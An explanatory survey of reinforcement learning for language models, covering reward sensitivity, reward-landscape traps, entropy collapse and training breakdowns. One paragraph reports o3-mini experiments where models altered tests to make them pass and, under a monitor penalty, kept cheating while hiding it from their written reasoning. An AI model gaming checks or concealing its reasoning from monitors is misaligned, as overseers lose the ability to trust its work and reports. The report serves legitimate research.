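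The recursion treats each question separately, but one network answers them all, so an update for one question changes the answers to others, as in the deep Q-networks with high churn. Mroueh gives a general bound that covers such errors: if the errors of all rounds, measured as differences in probability, add up to at most δ, the success rate ends within 2δ of the fixed point. The bound is useful only if this total stays small throughout training.

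Mroueh tested the theory by training a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. With β = 0.1 and p_ref = 0.2, the recursion gives a rate of almost 1 after one round, so it predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Part of the shortfall may be because the model didn't train on the test questions. Success rates on some individual questions rose quickly to 1, while others oscillated. Rates that started at 0 hardly changed, which fits the theory, since a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

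### When two answers are almost tied

Each round of the recursion multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference model. A tiny difference in reward between correct answers can change these proportions completely.

Suppose a model can prove a theorem with a short proof or a long one, and both are correct. Every mixture of the two earns a reward of 1. Adding a bonus of 0.001 for short proofs makes it optimal to write only short proofs, while a penalty of the same size makes it optimal to write only long ones.

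Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved that such jumps are possible wherever the best actions tie. The optimal values are stable, since they change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward. To show that the policy can jump, Xu takes the table of optimal values, raises the entry of one tied action by a small amount, and uses the Bellman equation to find rewards for which the new table is optimal. These rewards differ from the originals by at most 1 + γ times that amount, but the raised action is now the only best one in that state. Rewards of 0 and 1 make ties common, because many lines of reasoning end in the same correct answer.

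A KL penalty turns the jump into a slope. If the reference model writes both proofs equally often and the short one earns d more, the best policy under the penalty writes short proofs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/β)):

| Extra reward d for short proofs | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0% | 27% | 49.75% |
| 0 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 73% | 50.25% |
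| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 73% |

Moving the share from 10% to 90% requires d to change by about 4.4β, which is 0.44 when β is 0.1. The share also depends on the reference model. If that model writes nine long proofs for every short one, the short proof needs an advantage of 2.2β for the two to be equally likely.

Xu proves a similar result for an entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight α, the action probabilities in a state shift by at most the largest change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ).

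These calculations assume that the rewards enter the objective unchanged, but GRPO normalises them first. Suppose all the answers to a question are correct, and half of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.005, so short answers get a normalised reward of +1 and long ones −1. With β = 1 and ε = 0, one idealised round raises the share of short answers from 50% to 88%, and further rounds take it to almost 100%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share would rise to only 50.25%. A larger ε limits this amplification, and with ε = 0.00001 the share settles at about 91%.

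Training can change a policy gradually even when the best policy jumps. With the natural gradient and a step size of 0.4, a reward difference of 0.001 takes about 5,500 updates to move the policy from an even split to 90%. Someone who stopped the run early would see hardly any change.

### Evidence for sensitivity to the reward

Xu tested sensitivity on a 72-billion-parameter model that processes text and images. Three reward models scored its answers for safety, human values and general quality. Two training runs differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model, and the resulting policies had noticeably different scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks. A third run, which left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, also gave a large difference. Each setting had only one trained model, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

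Most of the other evidence Xu reviews concerns rewards that leave something out. In experiments on OpenAI's o3-mini models, the weak version of a reward for programming tasks checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to alter the tests, and attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. When the researchers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, some cheating continued, but the written reasoning no longer revealed it. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies, but nobody knows how large the change in reward was, so it isn't clear that a small change caused it.

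An added reward can also select a better policy from several that earn the same original reward. In one method that Xu describes, the reward falls by 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which the model's reasoning misses a requested length. The models learned to match the requested length while staying accurate. This penalty isn't tiny, though, since missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3.

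### Can training on a final answer get trapped?

Training may be unable to reach a best policy even when one exists. If only the final answer earns a reward, a policy that gets most of the steps right may still gain nothing from correcting one more. In *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) studied this problem in a task small enough for exact calculation.

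The model reads a sequence of symbols and has to compute their running product from a fixed multiplication table. It writes one token per symbol and gets a reward of 1 only if the last token is the correct product. The table is a Latin square, meaning each symbol appears once in every row and column. With two symbols, the task can be to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity).

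The policy is a table. In the simplest version, each entry specifies what the model writes at a particular step, given the current symbol and the model's previous token. Rubin and Ringel treat a deterministic policy as a spin glass, a physical system of many interacting spins, where each entry is a spin and the energy is minus the success rate. A trap is a policy from which no sequence of single-entry changes can raise the success rate without lowering it first.

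A parity task with two bits shows why the neutral changes matter. Suppose the model always writes 0 after the first bit and then copies the second bit. It is right when the first bit is 0, which is half the time, and no single change improves on this. But the entries for a previous token of 1 are never in use, so one of them can change at no cost:

1. The model is set to write 1 if the previous token is 1 and the second bit is 0. The success rate stays at 50%.
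2. It now writes 1 after a first bit of 1, and the rate rises to 75%.
3. Finally, it writes 0 if the previous token and the second bit are both 1, and the rate reaches 100%.

Rubin and Ringel proved that such a path exists from every deterministic policy, for any Latin square and any length, if each step has its own entries and the input symbols are independent and uniformly random. The proof looks for the first step at which two different running products lead to the same token. From then on, the model treats the two products identically. The number of tokens equals the number of possible products, so some token must be unused at that step. Changing that token's entries at the next step doesn't affect the success rate, so they can be set to the right values for one of the two products. The model can then be changed to write the unused token for that product. Repeating this at later steps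 removes every such collision, and correcting the last step brings the success rate to 100%.

The path also works for policies that choose at random. The success rate is linear in each entry's probabilities, so replacing an entry gradually never lowers the rate below its starting value.

The proof covers only policies that read the current symbol and the previous token. For policies that read more symbols, the evidence comes from a random search. The search changes one entry at a time and, in effect, rejects a change only if it lowers the success rate. All 268 searches in landscapes with separate entries for each step reached a 100% success rate, including 48 with policies that read more symbols.

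### Flat ground and real traps

Learning can be hard even when the landscape has no traps. Ten-bit parity has about 275 billion deterministic policies, of which 512 are always right and more than 99% are right exactly half the time. The random search can prepare an unused entry for later use, but policy gradient can't, because the gradient for that entry is zero.

Rubin and Ringel compared the search with an RLVR procedure that calculates every success rate exactly. Some runs of this procedure also replaced 2% of the entries with random ones every ten iterations for part of the training. The table shows how many runs reached 100%:

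| Task, with separate entries for each step | Random search | RLVR | RLVR with random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 symbols | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, 8 symbols | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Irregular table of 5 symbols, length 8 | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Same table, policy also reads three symbols ahead, length 7 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

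Sampling noise can't explain the failures of RLVR, because the calculations were exact. Rubin and Ringel attribute the failures to ties. RLVR divides its probability evenly between tied actions and stays at that split, whereas the search can move freely among equally good policies. In the last task, the replacements raised the average success rate from 76% to 94%.

Real traps appeared when the assumptions of the proof failed. In one test, each bit of a parity task repeated the previous bit with probability 0.9. For up to eight bits there are at most 1.1 billion policies, so Rubin and Ringel checked them all. More than 99.99% of the local maxima could be escaped without lowering the success rate, but about one search in eight still ended in a trap. The traps were shortcuts that ignored one or two bits and were right 90% or 82% of the time. For example, a model can guess that a bit repeats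 the one before it. Escaping such a shortcut requires temporarily lowering the success rate by up to 4 percentage points.

Traps also appeared when the policy used the same entries at every step. An entry that is unused at one step may then be needed at another, so changing it can affect the success rate. This table had 4,525 entries, too many to check every policy. Rubin and Ringel started from the end points of 12 searches and followed every single-entry change that left the success rate the same. For 11 of the 12, they checked every policy they could reach this way, between 1 and 26,112 per end point, and found no way to improve. The last set was too large to finish. The average success rate at these end points was about 90%, and leaving a trap required failing on only a few more inputs.

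Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, share parameters across steps too, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Rubin and Ringel trained small transformers to imitate successive policies along the search paths and then moved the parameters in a straight line from each policy to the next. The success rate fell in 21 of the 180 moves, by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Rubin and Ringel also trained a transformer from scratch, rewarding only the last token and moving from short sequences to longer ones. With an entropy bonus of 0.1 or less, every run performed at chance on sequences of eight symbols. With a bonus of 0.3, five of eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy on addition modulo 5, and three of eight did so on the irregular table. With a bonus of 1, all five runs solved addition modulo 5, but accuracy on the irregular table fell back to about chance. These bonuses are 10 to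 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect them to damage a model that has already learned language.

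## Language models in long training runs: entropy collapse and breakdown

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers less varied. Each success raises the probability of the words that led to it, so the model tries alternatives less often and is less likely to find a better one. Researchers call this entropy collapse if it happens while there is still reward to gain. Long runs can also break down suddenly, with accuracy dropping to almost zero within a few hundred updates.

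### How success narrows the policy

Suppose a policy takes the better of two actions with probability p. Its entropy, in nats, is

$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

In a policy with two actions, as the probability p of one action rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06. The factor p(1 − p) in the policy gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.01, so each update changes the parameter about 25 times less. The policy also takes the other action only once in 100 attempts, compared with once in two before. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite a general result that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy.

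This does no harm if the more likely action is the best available. But if a third action would earn more reward, a policy this certain will rarely try it, and training can stay on a plateau like the one in the three-armed bandit.

Reinforcing a correct action can raise or lower a policy's entropy. If a policy chooses between two actions and the correct one has a probability of 0.2, making it more likely raises the entropy until the two are equally likely. An update lowers the entropy when the covariance between an action's log probability and its advantage is positive, and raises it when the covariance is negative. If the correct action has probability p and earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0, this covariance is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), which is −0.22 at p = 0.2 and +0.22 at p = 0.8. A pretrained language model usually favours good words already, so the covariance is mostly positive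 and the entropy falls.

For language models, researchers average the entropy over the tokens of many answers. The model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) started at 0.37 nats per token, the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 88% and 12%.

### A fitted curve between entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly models lose entropy in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families on reasoning tasks, using GRPO and two other algorithms without a KL penalty. According to a published summary of the paper, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of a run.

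Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve relates the test score R to the entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When the researchers fitted them to the first 36 updates, the curve predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. At zero entropy, the curve gives a score of b − a, which the researchers interpret as a ceiling.

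The two percentages above follow almost directly from the curve. If a model starts at 0.37 nats and loses 73% of that, the formula gives about 77% of the possible gain, whatever a and b are. But the curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, since both could result from training. With fixed constants, it also implies that a policy with more entropy should score lower, yet the remedies Cui and colleagues developed raised both entropy and scores. The ceiling therefore seems to apply to training without entropy control, not to the model itself.

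Cui and colleagues found that the standard remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, did little good. Their own methods act only on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports these scores for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters:

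| Method | 7B, average of seven maths tests | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. The largest gains were on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems per test, where 15 percentage points equals 4.5 problems.

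*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later comparison, found that no method was consistently best. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov at 7 billion, but a third method, DAPO, had the highest accuracy at 7 billion on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 61% on MATH500 at 3 billion parameters and 71% at 7 billion. Whole answers can vary a lot even when the entropy per token is low. For example, 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each add up to 10 nats, which corresponds to about 22,000 equally likely answers, although many may differ only in wording.

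### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

Researchers disagree about why entropy falls. One group of explanations holds that it would fall even in a flawless implementation.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the next token is either a common one with probability 0.9 or a rare one with probability 0.1, and the answer is correct. For small steps, reinforcing the common token lowers the entropy by 0.04 times the product of the step size and the advantage, while reinforcing the rare token raises it by 0.36 times that product. The common token is chosen nine times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly on average if the advantage is independent of which token the model chose.

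Luo and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any set of probabilities, so the higher frequency of common tokens can't by itself explain the collapse. Common tokens must also tend to have higher advantages, as they do when the model's first preferences are mostly right. Luo and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which, once entropy starts to fall, the model samples rare tokens less often, which weakens the updates that could raise entropy again.

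Random noise can reduce entropy even without a link between probability and advantage. Suppose an update is equally likely to move a probability of 0.5 up to 0.6 or down to 0.4. The average probability stays at 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. When a model trains on its own answers and every answer gets a reward of 1, the average update is zero but the expected entropy falls.

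They then gave every answer a reward of −1. The average update is still zero, and the theory again predicts that entropy will fall, even though penalizing the most likely answers most often might seem to raise it. Entropy did fall in the experiment, because rare, large drops outweighed the slight increases from most updates.

The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along each update, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the entropy curve lies below the curve. For a policy with two actions and one parameter, this holds only while the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82, so the theorem covers the beginning of a collapse better than the end.

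### The part played by clipping

Other researchers blame entropy collapse on clipping, the limits that PPO and GRPO place on changes in a token's probability. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never holds it back. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restraining rare tokens, while the lower limit raises entropy by protecting them from a rapid decline.

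*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems by switching off one limit at a time. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. DAPO uses the same principle and raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Chen and colleagues also vary the limits with the token's probability, allowing more room for rare tokens, and change them during training. In one schedule, entropy first rises to encourage exploration and then falls so that outputs become consistent.

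Clipping can't be the whole cause of entropy collapse. If the algorithm makes only one update from each batch, the old and new probabilities are still equal when it computes the gradient, so the clipping limits have no effect. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, which reused each batch for several updates, with RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method that made one update per batch. The policy lost nearly 90% of its entropy under GRPO and considerably less under RLOO, though it could still lose a meaningful amount under RLOO. The two algorithms also scale advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse.

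*Clip-Low Increases Entropy* itself reports that training on true rewards lowers entropy, and attributes this to the suppression of incorrect reasoning.

### Rounding errors that look like collapse

Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the collapse to low numerical precision. Language-model training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. Common training software rounds the log probabilities to this format before it calculates the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's.

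For a token with a probability of about 0.7%, the log probability is near −5, where bfloat16 can represent only values 1/32 apart. A true ratio of 1.19 may then be computed as 1.206, above the upper limit, so the algorithm stops raising the token's probability too early. A true ratio of 0.795 may be computed as 0.804, so the algorithm keeps lowering a probability that has already reached its limit. Petrenko and colleagues found that tokens did reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than at full precision, which is the opposite of the effect of DAPO's adjustment.

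The researchers also prove that rounding raises the average ratio, but for a log probability near −5 the increase is only about 0.01%, so the theorem doesn't establish how much entropy is lost this way. Stronger evidence comes from a training comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a test in which models carry out tasks with software tools. DAPO's entropy collapsed with the usual settings, but it rose quickly after the researchers removed the rounding and switched training to float16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision.

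They conclude that some collapses in earlier studies may have been artefacts of numerical precision. The reversal shows this for only one model and one task, and both changes were made together. Rounding also fits the other explanations, since Huang and colleagues list numerical precision as a source of noise.

### Why small changes can reverse the trend

A result from Luo and colleagues helps reconcile these findings. Most of the upward and downward effects on entropy cancel, and under certain assumptions the remainder, as a share of the total, is inversely proportional to the length of the answer. A small change can therefore decide whether entropy rises or falls. Reversing the trend by changing the clipping or the precision shows that the setting affects entropy, but not that it caused the original trend.

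To counter entropy collapse, the STARE method gives more weight to the most surprising tokens in correct answers, but only while entropy is below a target. On the two AIME tests, its average accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points higher than that of DAPO and other methods.

Petrenko and colleagues also use feedback. One of their methods, REPO, raises the advantage of rare tokens and lowers that of common ones. The strength of this correction doubles when entropy is below its initial level. When entropy is above that level, the strength halves and can eventually change sign. One version is equivalent to an entropy bonus with an adjustable weight. A fixed bonus may have failed in earlier work because the right weight changes during training.

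Without such feedback, a correction for entropy collapse can overshoot. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, entropy sometimes grew uncontrollably under DAPO. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and two later versions whose entropy exploded.

Petrenko and colleagues found that accuracy was more closely related to entropy over the whole run than to final entropy. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. They also trained models on mathematics and then AppWorld, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept learning. The GRPO result resembles the loss of plasticity in the simulated ants, but Petrenko and colleagues attribute it to a lack of exploration rather than damage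 to the network.

### Telling collapse from settling

A policy that has found the best answers should lose entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't mean training has failed. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for falling entropy together with a reward that has stopped improving. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Each training step used 512 attempts.

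Their trigger compares moving averages of the entropy H and the answer score a at step u with those w steps earlier:

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a.$$

If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the run returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse. The score *a* measures only whether the answer is correct, so bonuses and penalties for the agent's behaviour can't hide a plateau.

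In the reported run, training resumed from step 20 with the earlier parameters and optimiser state, a higher entropy bonus (0.005) and a lower learning rate (1.5 × 10⁻⁶, down from 2 × 10⁻⁶). Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than in the original continuation.

The size of the gain is hard to determine because Tai and colleagues show the comparison only in a chart. At step 25, the resumed agent answered 42.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images, when it could use 75 rounds. With a limit of 50 rounds, the reported score is 35.7%, so a larger budget alone can add several points. The rescue also changed the bonus and the learning rate together, in a single run.

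A policy that is already close to the best possible one also shows falling entropy and a flat reward, so the trigger alone isn't enough to distinguish collapse from settling. If the run resumed after the rollback reaches a higher reward, the first plateau was premature. If it returns to the same level, the policy may have settled, though more exploration might still find a better one.

Tai and colleagues prefer this to a strong entropy bonus from the start, because early training already explores a lot and extra randomness could interfere with behaviour the agent has just learned. Rolling back takes fairly little time compared with continuing a stalled run. From step 6 on, generating the answers took about 25 minutes per step, so repeating five steps takes roughly two hours of sampling.

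### Sudden breakdown

A policy usually keeps the performance it has reached after entropy collapse, but loses nearly all of it in a breakdown. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and never recovered. Clip-Cov was designed to prevent entropy collapse, so guarding against collapse doesn't rule out a breakdown.

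During the fall, the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. A response cut off before its final answer fails even if its reasoning is good.

Once nearly every attempt fails, the model gets almost no training signal, because a group with no correct answer gives no policy gradient. Clip-Cov can't restore the signal, because it only selects among existing gradients. Without a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier policy, a success rate of zero is practically a fixed point. This explains why the model didn't recover, but not why its answers began to get longer.

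### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Biased gradients can also make training unstable. Large training systems commonly use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, for example because they round numbers differently.

The policy gradient is an average over answers from the policy being trained. If the sampler generates answers from a slightly different policy, the average gives some of them too much weight and others too little. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. For example, a token with a probability of 1% in the trainer and 2% in the sampler gets a weight of 0.5.

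Stale data cause the same kind of error. The sampler may have used an older version of the parameters, or the trainer may already have made several updates from the same batch. The ratio for a token combines both problems:

$$\frac{\text{trainer now}}{\text{sampler then}}=\frac{\text{trainer then}}{\text{sampler then}}\times\frac{\text{trainer now}}{\text{trainer then}}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the disagreement between the programs, and the second measures how far the policy has moved since.

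Small errors in token probabilities matter because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Most algorithms correct each token separately, which amounts to adding the errors instead of multiplying the ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, adding gives the whole answer a weight of 1.1, close to the true 1.105. With a ratio of 1.001, adding gives 2 instead of 2.7, and with 1.003 it gives 4 instead of 20. The approximation is usually closer for real answers because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

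*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, treats the usual token-by-token objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole answers. The approximation is accurate only while the ratios stay close to 1. In the team's experiments, importance sampling and clipping both stabilised training, and the team's explanation is that they keep the approximation valid.

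The disagreement between sampler and trainer is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A tiny difference in the router's scores can send the token to a different expert, which may abruptly change the token's probability, much as a tiny change in value estimates can switch a greedy action. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording which experts the sampler used and making the trainer use the same ones. The Qwen team found that this kind of reuse stabilised training.

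Replay introduces its own gradient error because the recorded routing choices go out of date as the router learns. *PR2* (2026) derives a bound on this error, which grows with the staleness of the routes, and presents a method meant to predict how the router will change over the next few updates.

Higher precision reduces the disagreement at its source. Petrenko and colleagues found that the sampler's and trainer's probabilities agreed much better in float16 than in bfloat16. With float16 and one update per batch, plain RLOO trained a 32-billion-parameter model to 79% on AppWorld's normal test and 71% on its harder one, the best results on that benchmark when they were submitted. However, the sampler in this setup has to wait for every update to finish. Methods that tolerate slightly old data let the sampler and trainer run at the same time, so developers have to trade some stability for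 speed.

### How long stable runs last

Luo and colleagues kept entropy within its target range for more than 5,000 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for more than 1,500 steps with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. These are long runs for this research. Cui and colleagues trained for roughly 2,400 updates, but a run of that length would have missed the breakdown of the Clip-Cov model, whose accuracy was still 60.8% after 3,600 steps.

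Step counts are hard to compare across studies because the amount of work per step varies. Tai and colleagues' reported run has only 25 steps, but these used 12,800 attempts, each with up to 75 rounds of tool use. They limited attempts to 25 rounds for the first five steps and 50 for the next ten, so that a weak agent would not waste time on long searches. In a separate run that allowed 75 rounds from the start, validation accuracy began at about the same level as with 25 rounds and then declined.
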